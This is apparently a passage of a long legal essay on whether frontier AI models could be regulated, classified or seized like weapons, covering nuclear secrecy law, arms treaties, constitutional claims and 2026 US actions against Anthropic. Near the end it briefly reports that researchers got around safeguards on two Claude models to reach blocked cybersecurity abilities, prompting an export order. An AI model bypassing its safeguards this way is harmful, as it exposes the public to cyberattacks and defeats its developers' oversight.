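Zhang and Henderson's *AI “Born Secret”?* argues that the doctrine could apply to AI. A language model combines scattered public facts, as Morland did, and may produce a weapon design that nobody has published. Zhang and Henderson think a model that provides such a design may well be communicating Restricted Data. They mention John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate who designed an atomic bomb on paper from public information in 1976. The government then classified his work. As models reach and pass the level of a physics student, their developers are more likely to run into the same law.

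They distinguish between open and closed models. If anyone who downloads an open-weight model can extract a bomb design from it, the weights themselves might be Restricted Data. The developer of a closed model can filter its answers, so perhaps only an unfiltered answer would be Restricted Data. The wording of the law gives their argument some support, because since 1946 it has covered any "information involving or incorporating" Restricted Data, which is broad enough to include a file of numbers.

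Developers could also find it hard to plead ignorance. Warren relied largely on the article's dangerous content to infer that the magazine had reason to expect harm. AI companies publish warnings that future models may help people make nuclear weapons, and Zhang and Henderson think a prosecutor could use those warnings as evidence.

The Energy Department's regulations, in eCFR's *Determining if Information is RD, FRD, or TFNI*, make the doctrine less automatic than its name suggests. Only the secretary or deputy secretary of energy may classify privately generated information as Restricted Data, and they must do so in writing. The department must announce the decision publicly, without revealing the details. Officials presume that basic physics, chemistry and mathematics are unclassified, and they may not classify new information if there is significant doubt about the need. Zhang and Henderson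 see a "high chance" of liability even for answers assembled from public sources. That seems too strong for a developer whose model no official has examined, although the statute is broad enough to make the risk real.

If the department did classify a model's weights, the developer could not publish them and would have to limit access to people with security clearances. Classification would not make the government the owner of the weights. The law has no equivalent doctrine for virology or software flaws, where models have so far caused more concern. The Federation of American Scientists anticipated this gap when it suggested in its brief to Warren that genetic engineering might one day produce "means of destruction that ought not be published".

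### Treaties that bind states too

The main nuclear treaty is the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970. It recognizes as nuclear-weapon states the five countries that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China. Under Article I, these five may not transfer nuclear weapons, or control over them, to "any recipient whatsoever", which includes companies and individuals as well as governments. They also may not help other states get such weapons. Under Article II, every other member promises not to make or acquire them.

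India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. These four and the recognized five are the nine states that have nuclear weapons. About 185 other countries have given up the right to build them, so Germany and Japan, like Anthropic, may not own a nuclear bomb. Even the recognized five have no permanent right to their weapons, because Article VI commits all members to negotiate towards disarmament.

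The treaties on biological and chemical weapons each have more than 185 members and apply the same rules to all of them. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, may never develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire biological weapons. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons and requires members to destroy any they have. The United States finished destroying its declared chemical weapons in July 2023. The convention lets a member keep up to one tonne of the most dangerous listed chemicals, including nerve agents, for medicine, research and testing protective equipment.

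The chemical convention relies on inspections, which extend to private factories because the same plant can often make pesticides or weapons. The biological convention has no inspectorate. Its members have failed for decades to agree on one, partly because a small laboratory can grow a pathogen and quickly destroy the evidence. AI models are more like biological weapons than nuclear ones in this respect, because a copy of a model's weights is easy to hide and delete.

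Congress has passed criminal laws to carry out both conventions. Section 175 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code punishes with up to life in prison anyone who possesses a biological agent for use as a weapon. It also bans possessing types or quantities of agents that a peaceful purpose cannot justify. Section 229 bans chemical weapons and defines them broadly enough to cover almost any toxic chemical used to hurt people.

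Federal prosecutors relied on that breadth when they used Section 229 against Carol Anne Bond, a Pennsylvania woman who had spread irritant chemicals on a rival's car, mailbox and doorknob, giving the rival a minor burn on the thumb. The Supreme Court threw out the conviction in 2014 because the majority did not believe Congress had meant a law about chemical warfare to cover a domestic quarrel. A law that defined AI weapons by their capacity for harm would probably need similar narrowing.

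### Resolution 1540 and private groups

Treaties mostly bind only the states that join them, but in 2004 the UN Security Council imposed duties on every UN member. It acted soon after investigators exposed the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan's network, which had sold equipment for enriching uranium to Libya, Iran and North Korea.

Resolution 1540 forbids states from helping non-state actors obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Every state must also outlaw attempts by these actors to obtain such weapons, and must secure the relevant materials and control their export. This is the closest that international law comes to Smith's premise. It also counts against Thompson's view that international law is "fake", because many governments have rewritten their criminal and export laws to comply, though enforcement is uneven.

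The resolution defines a non-state actor as a person or entity "not acting under the lawful authority of any State" in the activity concerned. A terrorist group fits this definition, but a company assembling warheads at Pantex does not. The rule depends on authorization, much as Weber's definition of the state does. It would forbid a private company to build a bomb for itself, but it would not require the state to do the building.

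### Where "states alone" is true

These rules, together with the ordinary treatment of conventional arms, give different answers about who may have each kind of weapon.

| Weapon | May states hold it? | May private persons hold it? | May firms make or operate it under contract? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Five may under the NPT; four others hold it outside the treaty | No | Yes; in the United States, firms run government-owned plants |
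| Biological | No, if they have joined the convention | No | No, though firms may develop vaccines and other defences |
| Chemical | No, if they have joined the convention | No | No, though firms have destroyed old stockpiles under contract |
| Most conventional arms | Yes | Some, often with a licence or registration | Yes; firms usually own the factories, and the weapons until sale |

The law reserves only nuclear weapons for states, and only for some states. Governments agreed to ban biological and chemical weapons for everyone, including themselves. Private companies own most other arms before any government buys them.

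Smith's argument therefore depends on which weapon AI resembles. His example of a teenager who uses an AI agent to obtain an engineered virus suggests a biological weapon. The law denies those to the Pentagon too, but lets laboratories and companies work with viruses under safety rules. If AI is more like a fighter aircraft, a private company may develop and own it, and the government may restrict who buys it. The government would have a capability that it denies to companies only if AI is treated like a nuclear weapon. Even then, the law would deny that capability to most governments, which neither Smith nor Thompson points out.

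The third premise is therefore true of nuclear weapons, but it would take a new law to make it true of AI. Smith could answer that he is describing a principle lawmakers should follow. The nuclear ban is a precedent for such a law, and the rule on anti-aircraft missiles shows that Congress can pass one without a treaty and for weapons that are not weapons of mass destruction.

### Uranium, weights and computing power

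Controls on plutonium and enriched uranium work partly because a weapon needs more than a few grams. The 1946 Commission could therefore safely supply a hospital with small amounts. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency can compare a plant's records with the material they find there. If a government takes uranium back, the previous holder no longer has it. The National Academies' *The McMahon Act*, named after the 1946 law's sponsor, notes that the law's original definitions of these materials survive with only slight changes.

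Anyone who holds model weights can copy them, so legal title would give the government little control unless it could also find and secure every copy. For closed models, the nuclear rules on custody are more useful than those on ownership. The government could require background checks for employees who can access the weights, inspect the computers that store them, and require a licence for any transfer. These measures would be useless once the weights were published, just as the injunction against Morland's article was useless once newspapers had printed the secret.

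Access to a closed model is something like the hospital's few grams, because customers get some of the model's abilities without getting its weights. Computing power is an even closer match to uranium, and lawmakers could borrow the 1946 test for nuclear plants by exempting data centres too small to train a frontier model within a reasonable time and licensing the rest. But regulators would have to keep revising the threshold for computing power as algorithms improve, whereas physics sets the amount of plutonium that a bomb needs.

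Two proposals follow the 1954 Act rather than the state ownership of 1946. The National Interest's *AI Regulatory Lessons from the Atomic Age* (2025) recommends commercial development under clear, centralized federal rules. Poneman also wants Congress to pass a comprehensive law while AI is still young, and thinks a new Manhattan Project would be the wrong model because the main developers, their investments and their intellectual property are already private. Private ownership makes licensing easier to copy than state ownership, but the industry governed by the 1954 Act could not operate without government fuel. AI developers do not depend on the government in this way, so a licensing agency would start with much less leverage over them.

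The 1954 Act also gave the Commission emergency powers that did not require permanent state ownership. Only after Congress declared a war or national emergency could the Commission suspend licences, take back nuclear material, or order the operation of a private reactor, and the government had to compensate owners for any damage. An equivalent for AI could let the government direct a developer's data centres in a crisis and return them afterwards.

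## What the US Constitution protects for private owners

If the US government banned a frontier model or took it from its developer, the developer would sue. It could argue that the model is a weapon the Constitution lets people keep, that publishing or running the model is a form of speech, that the government must pay for the model, or that whoever ordered the seizure had no power to order it. The weapons argument is the weakest, and only someone who accepts Smith's premise that AI is a weapon can make it.

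### The right to bear arms

The Second Amendment, adopted in 1791, protects "the right of the people to keep and bear Arms". In *District of Columbia v. Heller* (2008), the Supreme Court struck down a ban on keeping handguns at home and held that individuals have a right to weapons for self-defence. It based the limits of that right on an old tradition of banning "dangerous and unusual" weapons, and concluded that the amendment covers the kinds of weapon in common use. In Noahpinion, Smith instead attributes the limits to the state's need for a monopoly on force. The Court, however, accepted that the founders valued armed citizens partly for their ability to resist a tyrannical government, which is nearly the opposite of Smith's theory.

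Americans can own Smith's tank with a working gun only if they meet demanding registration rules. Under *Title 26, Chapter 53* of the Internal Revenue Code, known as the National Firearms Act, a buyer must submit fingerprints and a photograph and may not take possession until officials approve the transfer. A shell with more than a quarter of an ounce of explosive is itself a destructive device, so the owner must register each one. Anyone who skips these steps risks ten years in prison. The ATF guide *National Firearms Act (NFA)* explains that a person may even make such a weapon with prior approval.

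Jalopnik's *Owning A Military Tank Is Legal In All 50 States* reports that an ordinary person has little chance of getting a permit for a working tank gun in some states and no chance in others. ClearanceJobs notes that some owners avoid the problem by having the gun deactivated. Congress has been stricter about machine guns and has barred private individuals from owning newly made ones since 1986.

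### Whether a model is an "arm"

The justices in *Heller* used old dictionaries to decide what the founders meant by "arms". Teaching American History's *District of Columbia v. Heller*, an edited text of the opinion, includes Samuel Johnson's 1773 definition, "weapons of offence, or armour of defence". A 1771 legal dictionary defined arms as anything a man wears for his defence, takes into his hands, or uses in anger to strike or throw at somebody. The right extends to weapons invented since then, but they must be "bearable", meaning a person can carry them.

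A frontier model does not fit this description well. It is a file of numbers, which a person cannot use to strike an enemy, and the computers that run it fill a building. A small open-weight model on a laptop is portable, and somebody who used it to keep intruders out of a home network might call it armour of defence.

*Future Weapons Are Already Protected by Second Amendment* (2025), from the gun-rights site Bearing Arms, argues that future attackers may be robots or hostile code, and that the amendment should therefore cover weapons against robots. The argument is plausible for the article's own example, a rifle that disables electronics with an electromagnetic pulse, because a person could carry and fire it. *Everything Is Not Terminator AI and Autonomous Weapons Under the Second Amendment* (Weaver, 2022) considers firearms that contain AI, which is also a fairly easy case because a gun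 is still an arm when software helps to aim it. Neither example shows that software is an arm by itself, and no American court appears to have held that it is.

An AI company would also have difficulty invoking *Heller*, because the right it describes belongs to individuals. The company might have to argue on behalf of its customers, as gun dealers have done.

### Common use and unusual danger

If a court accepted that an AI agent is an arm, its constitutional protection would depend largely on *Khaya v. Cook County*, which the Supreme Court heard on 2 December 2026. The case concerns bans on AR-15s and similar semiautomatic rifles in Connecticut and in the Illinois county that includes Chicago. CBS News' *Supreme Court appears closely split over constitutionality of AR-15 bans* reports that the challengers argue these rifles are in common use because millions of Americans own them for lawful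 purposes. Elizabeth Prelogar, who defended the bans, argued that legislatures may prohibit an "unusually dangerous" weapon, meaning one whose technical capabilities make it an outlier among arms.

Under a test the Court adopted in 2022, the government must also show that a gun law is consistent with the country's historical tradition. Prelogar pointed to old bans on crossbows, trap guns and Bowie knives. Justice Amy Coney Barrett doubted both sides' standards. *Amy Coney Barrett confronts gun rights lawyer on 'social problem' of AR-15s* (Gooding, 2026) describes her concern that many of the reasons for calling the rifles dangerous also apply to semiautomatic handguns, which *Heller* protects. The Court should decide by early July 2027.

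Under the common-use test, calling AI a weapon, as Smith does, offers its owners a constitutional defence that they would not have if it were ordinary software. Smith complains that developers have put a powerful weapon into the hands of the entire populace. If he is right, AI agents are weapons in common use, and nearly everyone who has one uses it lawfully, which is what the challengers say about the AR-15. Justice Neil Gorsuch raised the underlying problem at the hearing when he warned that legislatures could lose some of their power over a gun if they failed to regulate it before it became popular.

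The defence would probably still fail. Most people use AI agents for office work, and a court could say that this is not common use as a weapon. The defence also weakens as AI becomes more dangerous, because a weapon comparable to a nuclear bomb would be dangerous and unusual under any interpretation. The government would have more trouble if it called AI a weapon to ban agents only about as dangerous as a rifle.

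### Code as speech

The First Amendment, which forbids laws "abridging the freedom of speech", gives developers a better argument. The main precedents come from the encryption controls of the 1990s. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, wanted to publish an encryption program, but the export rules required him to get a licence first. He had written it in source code, which people can read and which a computer translates into object code for machines.

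In *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999), a divided appeals court ruled for Bernstein because cryptographers use source code to exchange ideas. The court withdrew its opinion when it agreed to rehear the case, and the rehearing never took place. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court went further and held that the First Amendment protects source code in general. It compared code to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians use to communicate. It added that courts should consider what a program does when deciding how far the government may regulate it.

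A third appeals court took a narrower view in February 2026. Defense Distributed, a Texas company, publishes files for 3D-printing guns, and New Jersey had made it a crime to distribute such files to unlicensed people in the state. The company argued that all code is speech. Krause (2026), writing for the court in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, rejected this argument. She reasoned that a musical score has no purely functional use, whereas code can make a machine act without expressing anything to anyone. Borrowing a scholar's example, she added that nobody has a First Amendment right to rob a bank, even if doing so is the most instructive way to teach bank robbery.

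To decide whether the First Amendment covers code, courts must consider whether it is source or object code, how people use it, who is communicating with whom, what the program is for, and what it communicates, if anything. Defense Distributed lost because its complaint gave too few facts about its files. According to Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026), the ruling still improved technology companies' chances because the court accepted that code can be speech. Knapp's *Third Circuit won't revisit ruling upholding New Jersey ghost gun file restrictions* (2026) reports that the judges refused in April to rehear the case. Defense Distributed (2026) then petitioned the Supreme Court to decide whether the First Amendment covers communicative code "without more".

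Model weights do badly on almost all of Krause's criteria. A training run produces them, their main purpose is to make a computer work, and nobody can read ideas from a list of billions of numbers. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, reach a similar conclusion by comparing a model with a skyscraper, whose plans contain both architectural expression and instructions for keeping the building up. They expect courts to protect training algorithms, which engineers write, read and discuss, but not the weights.

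They overstate *Bernstein*, though, when they say that the court declined to protect object code. As Krause points out, the court expressed no opinion on the matter. In 2001 another appeals court presumed that the First Amendment covers even object code when one programmer is communicating with another. A scientist who publishes weights so that colleagues can study them would therefore have a better First Amendment claim than a company that only sells access to its model.

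### What a model writes and how its developer trains it

A ban on running a model would also stop its customers from using it to write. Mark and Scher think courts would treat the resulting text as the customer's speech, amplified by a tool. They doubt that a model has speech rights of its own. Readers have rights too. In 1965 the Supreme Court protected Americans' right to receive communist propaganda from abroad, although its foreign authors had no obvious claim under the US Constitution.

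Developers could also argue that the way they train a model is a form of expression. *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) concerned laws in Florida and Texas that restricted how large social media platforms could remove or rank posts. A majority of the Supreme Court said that a platform engages in expression when it selects and arranges other people's speech according to its own standards. A company makes comparable choices when it trains a model to refuse some requests and to answer others in a certain way. If the government ordered Anthropic to train a version of Claude without those refusals, the company could argue that the government was dictating its speech.

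*Moody* is an uncertain basis for that claim. The Court sent both cases back without deciding whether the laws were valid, and it left open whether the First Amendment protects algorithms that respond only to users' behaviour. Barrett suggested in a separate opinion that the connection to human expression may weaken when a company leaves the judgement to an AI system. A contract term about autonomous weapons is even further from speech, because it restricts what a customer does. Anthropic made a different First Amendment claim, that the government was punishing it for its public position.

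The Supreme Court has also let Congress restrict who may own a channel for speech, unanimously upholding a law in January 2025 that required the Chinese company ByteDance to sell TikTok or lose access to the American market. The justices assumed that the law affected speech but found it justified by the need to keep Americans' data from the Chinese government. Congress would find it harder to use this reasoning to make an American company without ties to a foreign adversary give up its property.

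### Licences and secret research

A licensing system for AI would be easier to defend than a ban on publishing research. Mark and Scher classify a requirement to get a licence before releasing a model as an "administrative prior restraint", a rule that people must get official permission before speaking. Courts allow such rules if the standards are clear, decisions are prompt, applicants can go to a judge, and the government has to justify a refusal. These safeguards may be unnecessary if the rule does not depend on what anyone says.

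How strictly a court reviewed the licence would depend on the tests an applicant had to pass. A test for whether a model tries to gain power or escape control mainly concerns conduct, so a court might ask only whether the test substantially serves an important public interest. A test for whether the model gives instructions for making a biological weapon depends on the content of its answers, so the government would have to meet strict scrutiny, which requires a compelling interest and a narrowly tailored rule.

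Mark and Scher think it could. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court let the government stop an American group from teaching peaceful conflict resolution to two designated terrorist organizations, without proof that either was about to attack the United States. A national security interest strong enough to justify that ban would probably also justify withholding a recipe for a pathogen. A developer might object that safety training changes a model's answers on unrelated subjects too, so a narrow test could have broad effects on speech. Mark and Scher acknowledge this problem and hope that a better understanding of models will reduce it.

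The government would have to meet a much higher standard to order that AI research be kept secret. Courts presume that a direct ban on publication is unconstitutional. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the government tried to stop newspapers from printing a secret history of the Vietnam War. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that it could do so only if publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage". One judge thought the government had met a standard like this when it sought to block Morland's hydrogen bomb article, though the resulting order was short-lived.

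Mark and Scher wrote in September 2025 that nobody had yet demonstrated destruction by AI. The government's 2026 cyber tests would give its lawyers more evidence, which might persuade a judge to block publication of a working method for attacking a power grid. But most AI research, such as a paper on how to train models more efficiently, is several steps away from any attack.

### Regulating property and taking it

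The Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking private property for public use "without just compensation", so it permits nationalization if the government pays. National defence easily counts as a public use, so a developer would mostly argue about whether the government had taken anything and what the property was worth.

Developers generally rely on secrecy to protect their weights. Musser (2026) explains in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause* that copyright requires a human author, but a mathematical training process produces the weights. Trade secrets, however, can be property under the Fifth Amendment, as the Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984). Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency data about its pesticides, which the agency could use when it considered competitors' products. The Court held that this use could be a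 taking, but only for data that the company had submitted while the law guaranteed confidentiality. An AI licensing law without such a guarantee might leave developers with a weaker claim.

xAI has tried to use this doctrine against California. A state law in force since January 2026 requires developers of generative AI to publish high-level information about their training data, including its sources and how they collected it. xAI argued that California was taking its trade secrets without payment. In March a federal judge refused to suspend the law because xAI had not shown that such general disclosures threatened any secret, and the company appealed. The judge did not reject the theory itself. A law that made developers publish their weights would be far more vulnerable, because publication destroys a trade secret. Musser found one case in which a court struck down an entire statute for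 this reason, a Massachusetts law that required tobacco companies to disclose their formulas.

Most regulation is not a taking, even when it costs the owner money. If a rule eliminates all economically beneficial use of the property, courts may automatically treat it as a taking, though judges disagree about whether this applies to anything except land. Otherwise, courts use the test from *Penn Central Transportation Co. v. City of New York* (1978) and consider how much value the owner lost, whether the rule upset reasonable expectations behind the investment, and how much it resembles an outright seizure. In 1979 the Supreme Court held that the government owed traders no compensation for banning the sale of eagle feathers they already owned, even though selling the feathers was their most profitable use.

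The government would therefore probably not have to compensate a company for a law that delayed a model's release for testing or prohibited its sale to unvetted customers. AI companies have warned for years that their products may become dangerous, so they could hardly say that regulation surprised them. The government would have to pay if it took title to the model or ordered the company to hand over its data centres.

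Intermediate cases are difficult when the government copies a company's model weights, because the company can still sell access to its model. If officials kept the copy secret and used it only for government work, the company might lose little more than one customer, but if they gave it to a competitor, the company could lose most of the advantage that made the secret valuable. A forced copy would therefore cost the government much less than nationalization, provided it could protect the copy from thieves.

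In an emergency, the government may owe property owners nothing. During the Second World War, the US Army destroyed oil depots in Manila to keep them from the advancing Japanese, and the Supreme Court later held that the owners had no right to compensation. That precedent might cover destroying a data centre to stop an attack in progress, but it would be much less help to a government that wanted to keep and use the data centre.

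### What Anthropic would cost

Compensation normally equals fair market value, the price a willing buyer would pay a willing seller on the date of the taking. Courts measure the owner's loss rather than the government's gain. If a model gave the United States a decisive military advantage that no private buyer could use, the government would not owe extra for it.

For a company with publicly traded shares, there is at least a price to start from. Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time on 19 November 2026, at $83 each. They closed 17 per cent higher that day, which valued the company at roughly $1.75 trillion, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). That implies about 18 billion shares. By 4 December, Fortune reported, the price was about 45 per cent above the original $83. The federal government spent about $7 trillion in the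 2025 fiscal year, which gives these comparisons:

| Price used | Price per share | Value of all the shares | As a percentage of annual federal spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offer price, 19 November | $83 | $1.50 trillion | 21% |
| Closing price, 19 November | about $97 | $1.75 trillion | 25% |
| Price on 4 December | about $120 | $2.17 trillion | 31% |

The compensation owed would depend heavily on the date of the taking. The shares fell below $83 within a week of the flotation, so a taking at that point would have cost less than $1.5 trillion. By 4 December it would have cost at least $670 billion more. The government could not lower the cost by announcing a seizure and waiting for the share price to fall, because courts generally disregard changes in value that the taking itself causes. Shareholders would find it harder to exclude a fall that followed an ordinary safety law from the valuation.

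A court might adjust the $2.17 trillion figure up or down. Stock prices reflect trades in small stakes, and buyers of whole companies usually pay more, but a buyer might pay less for an AI company whose researchers were likely to leave. The government would receive a working business in return, so the price is not the same as a loss to taxpayers. But to buy just one of several frontier developers, the government would first have to find more than twice what the United States spends on defence in a year.

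### Who can order a seizure

The main precedent on who may order such a seizure comes from the Korean War. In April 1952 President Harry Truman told his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The companies sued, and less than two months later the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 against Truman in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. Justice Hugo Black's majority opinion held that the president needed authority from Congress or the Constitution and had it from neither.

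Judges now rely more on Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion, which sorted presidential actions into three categories. A president's power is greatest when Congress has authorized the action, expressly or by implication. When Congress has neither granted nor denied the authority, the president acts in a "zone of twilight", where the outcome may depend on events. When the action conflicts with the will of Congress, the president's power is "at its lowest ebb", and a court can uphold the action only if the Constitution puts the matter beyond Congress's control.

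Suppose a president sent federal agents to seize Anthropic's weights and data centres, citing only the president's command of the armed forces. Truman made much the same argument while American troops were fighting, and Jackson replied that commanding the army does not put a president in command of the country's industry. The order would at best fall in the zone of twilight, and it might well fall in the lowest category. Congress has repeatedly specified when the government may requisition private property, so a president who ignored those procedures would be acting against Congress's implied wishes. The president would have the best chance if an attack were already under way and agents took only what they needed to stop it.

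A seizure by the president alone would also make payment uncertain. Black noted that earlier cases cast doubt on whether owners could recover compensation for property that officials took unlawfully. In his own opinion, Justice William Douglas argued more broadly that only Congress can authorize a seizure, because only Congress can raise the money to pay for it. His argument has some force when compensation could exceed $2 trillion.

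A president would be more likely to rely on an existing statute whose meaning is disputed, such as the Defense Production Act. The same order could then fall in Jackson's highest or lowest category, depending on how judges interpret the statute. Since *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), judges no longer defer to an agency's interpretation of an ambiguous law. Under the major questions doctrine, which the Supreme Court applied to climate rules in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), an agency also needs clear authorization from Congress to decide matters of great economic or political importance.

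Mark and Scher have "no doubt" that a licensing system for AI would raise such a question, and they conclude that no existing agency may impose one. They may be too confident where national security is involved, because Justice Brett Kavanaugh has argued that the doctrine does not ordinarily apply there. But the Court has been skeptical of presidents who claim large powers under old emergency laws. In February 2026 it held that a 1977 law allowing the president to "regulate" imports did not authorize tariffs. Since even that wording was not enough, the government would struggle to justify taking ownership of an AI company under a law that does not mention it.

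The problem mostly disappears if the owner agrees. Lawfare's *The Legal Bases for Government Stakes in Private Firms* says that companies that formally consent to a government stake, as the chipmaker Intel did in 2025, are unlikely to sue.

### What a new Act of Congress could change

A new Act authorizing a seizure would put the president in Jackson's strongest category. Congress has broad powers over interstate commerce and national defence, and it used them in 1946 to put nuclear material under federal ownership. An AI law could name the agency in charge, say what it may take and under what conditions, and provide the money. Such a law would remove the objection that defeated Truman and, if it were written clearly enough, the objection under the major questions doctrine.

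Careful drafting could address much of the remaining constitutional objection. A licensing law with deadlines, clear standards and access to a judge would answer most First Amendment objections to licences. If Congress regulated dangerous capabilities without describing AI as a weapon, developers would have little reason to invoke the Second Amendment. To protect the law against a takings claim, Musser recommends a procedure for settling compensation. In *Monsanto*, the Supreme Court accepted a system that sent disputes over the value of data to arbitration first, whereas the Massachusetts tobacco law had no way to compensate anyone.

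Congress could not abolish the duty to pay owners for property the government takes, or lower the standard for banning the publication of research, because both come from the Constitution. It also could not pass a bill of attainder, a law that punishes a named person or group without a trial. If Congress nationalized Anthropic alone soon after the company had quarrelled with the president, the company would argue that the law was a punishment. A law covering every developer above a certain size would be less open to that argument.

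Congress has taken information from a single named owner before. After Richard Nixon resigned in 1974, it passed a law giving the government custody of his presidential papers and tapes, which presidents had until then treated as their own property. The Supreme Court ruled in 1977 that this was not a bill of attainder, because Congress had good reasons other than punishing Nixon to preserve the records. In 1992 an appeals court held that the government still owed him compensation, and in 2000 the government settled with his estate for $18 million.

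## How the US government has restricted a private AI developer

During 2026, US officials threatened to force Anthropic to supply Claude, used an export order to cut off two of its newest models, and excluded the company from military work. Congress wrote none of the statutes behind these actions with frontier models in mind, and much of the legal argument was about how broadly their wording could be read. The powers officials used were narrower than seizure. The government has not tried to seize Anthropic, so no court has had to decide what the government would owe the company's shareholders.

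### Compelled supply under the Defense Production Act

In his ultimatum of 24 February, Hegseth threatened either to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, which implied that the military had to stop using Claude, or to invoke the Defense Production Act, which implied that the military needed Claude. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California later treated this contradiction as evidence that officials did not really expect Anthropic to sabotage its own product.

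Congress passed the Act in 1950, early in the Korean War, so that the president could direct private industry for national defence. President Biden applied it to AI in 2023, but only to make developers report on their training runs and safety tests. Hegseth was probably threatening to use Title I, which contains the power to compel companies. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, analysed the threat before the deadline passed. He is a law professor who later filed a brief on Anthropic's side, but he credits the government with several good arguments. He thinks the legality of an order would depend on exactly what it demanded.

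The most familiar power in Title I is the priority order, which requires a company to perform a defence contract before its other work. An AI developer short of computing capacity would have to answer the government's requests first. The Pentagon routinely uses priority orders, including for software. Nobody disputed them here, because the department's complaint was not about how quickly it was served.

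Title I also lets the president require a capable company to accept a contract it does not want. The president can also "allocate materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions national defence requires. The government used these powers to ration aluminium and copper during the Korean War, and to redirect medical supplies during the coronavirus pandemic. But courts have said little about the limits of these powers. Rozenshtein relies on James Baker, a former chief judge of the military's highest appeals court, who found that presidents have barely used the allocation power since the 1950s.

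According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), a president who invokes Title I must also find that the material is scarce and essential to national defence, and that the government could not otherwise meet its needs without badly disrupting the civilian market. That finding would have been awkward for Hegseth because he told Amodei at the same meeting that the department had many other vendors.

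Under these powers, the company keeps ownership of its model but must accept the government as a paying customer. The 1950 Act originally also let the president requisition property, but Congress allowed that power to lapse in 1953.

### Contract terms and forced retraining

Hegseth could have demanded the existing model without the two contractual prohibitions, and Rozenshtein thinks this was the most likely demand. The government and Anthropic would then have disputed whether Claude without the prohibitions is the same product. The government could argue that it is, because the weights and abilities would not change. Anthropic could reply that its usage policy is part of the service and that it does not sell Claude to anyone without one. Federal regulations normally let a company refuse an order for something it does not supply, or from a buyer who will not accept its regular terms, but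 the Commerce Department can override both exceptions.

Rozenshtein thinks the government has a slightly stronger case on this question, because the allocation power explicitly covers conditions. Claude Gov's usage policy also supports the government's case, because the policy was purely contractual and Anthropic could have dropped it without changing any software.

An order to retrain Claude so that it stopped refusing certain tasks would be much harder to defend, because a retrained model looks like a new product. Some agencies, including the Department of Homeland Security, have claimed that the Act lets the government make companies produce things they do not ordinarily make. Baker thinks Congress would have had to grant that power clearly, and it did not. The government's best textual argument is that the Act defines "services" to include the development of critical technology.

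The nearest precedent is the FBI's attempt in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. A magistrate judge in New York refused the government's request, saying Congress had chosen not to grant that authority. The FBI was relying on the All Writs Act, a general procedural statute, whereas the Defense Production Act expressly grants a power to compel. The government would therefore have a stronger case against Anthropic than it had against Apple. It would still have to overcome the Supreme Court's skepticism of government claims to sweeping powers under old statutes, and Anthropic's argument that training a model is expression.

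Hegseth's threat could be useful even if he later lost in court. Disobeying an order under the Act can bring criminal penalties, so Rozenshtein expected that Anthropic would have to comply under protest and ask a judge for emergency relief. That prospect might lead a company to settle. Anthropic did not, and Hegseth chose to exclude it instead. On 27 February, Trump again raised the possibility of compulsion, posting that he would use "the Full Power of the Presidency" if Anthropic was unhelpful during the phase-out, but no order under the Act followed.

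### A short renewal with no terms for AI

The compulsion powers were due to expire on 30 September 2026, but Congress extended them to 11 December in a stopgap spending law. The relevant section, in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), changes only the expiry date, so it contains no terms for AI. GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* reports that the law passed the Senate 90 to 6 and the House 370 to 48. Trump signed it in early September, and The Trucker's *Surface transportation among projects funded by new CR signed by Trump* (2026) lists defence production among the authorities it extended.

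As of 5 December 2026, the Act will expire in less than a week unless Congress extends it again. Congress usually does, and the Congressional Research Service counts at least 53 reauthorizations since 1950, though the Act lapsed for some weeks in October and November 2025.

A longer renewal, the DPA Modernization Act, is pending. It would extend the powers to 2031 and limit Title I to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. A House committee approved the bill by 41 votes to 0 in April. Representative Warren Davidson of Ohio tried to attach it to the annual defence legislation in an *Amendment to the Rules Committee Print 119–33* (Davidson, 2026).

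Under that bill, Hegseth could not have carried out his February threat merely because the president thought an order would help national defence. The added protection would be modest, however, because the president also declares national emergencies. AI appears in the bill only as a subject for a new subcommittee on emerging technology, which would study how AI affects defence production. Neither the stopgap nor the bill specifies whether the government can make a developer drop a usage restriction or retrain a model.

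### The export order of June 2026

On 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter about its Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 models. This was the government's most drastic action against the company's products, and it had no direct connection with the Pentagon dispute. Commerce uses such a letter to tell a single company that a particular export now needs a licence. The requirement takes effect without a public rulemaking, unlike most export controls, which are published rules that apply to every seller.

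The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that another American company had alerted senior officials to a weakness in the models' safeguards. Researchers had apparently found a way to use cybersecurity abilities that the safeguards were supposed to block. The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person, anywhere in the world, access to either model. A foreign person is roughly anyone who is neither an American citizen nor a permanent resident, so the rule also covered Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States.

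Anthropic said it had no technically feasible way to block only foreigners at short notice. It disabled both models for every user, including Americans.

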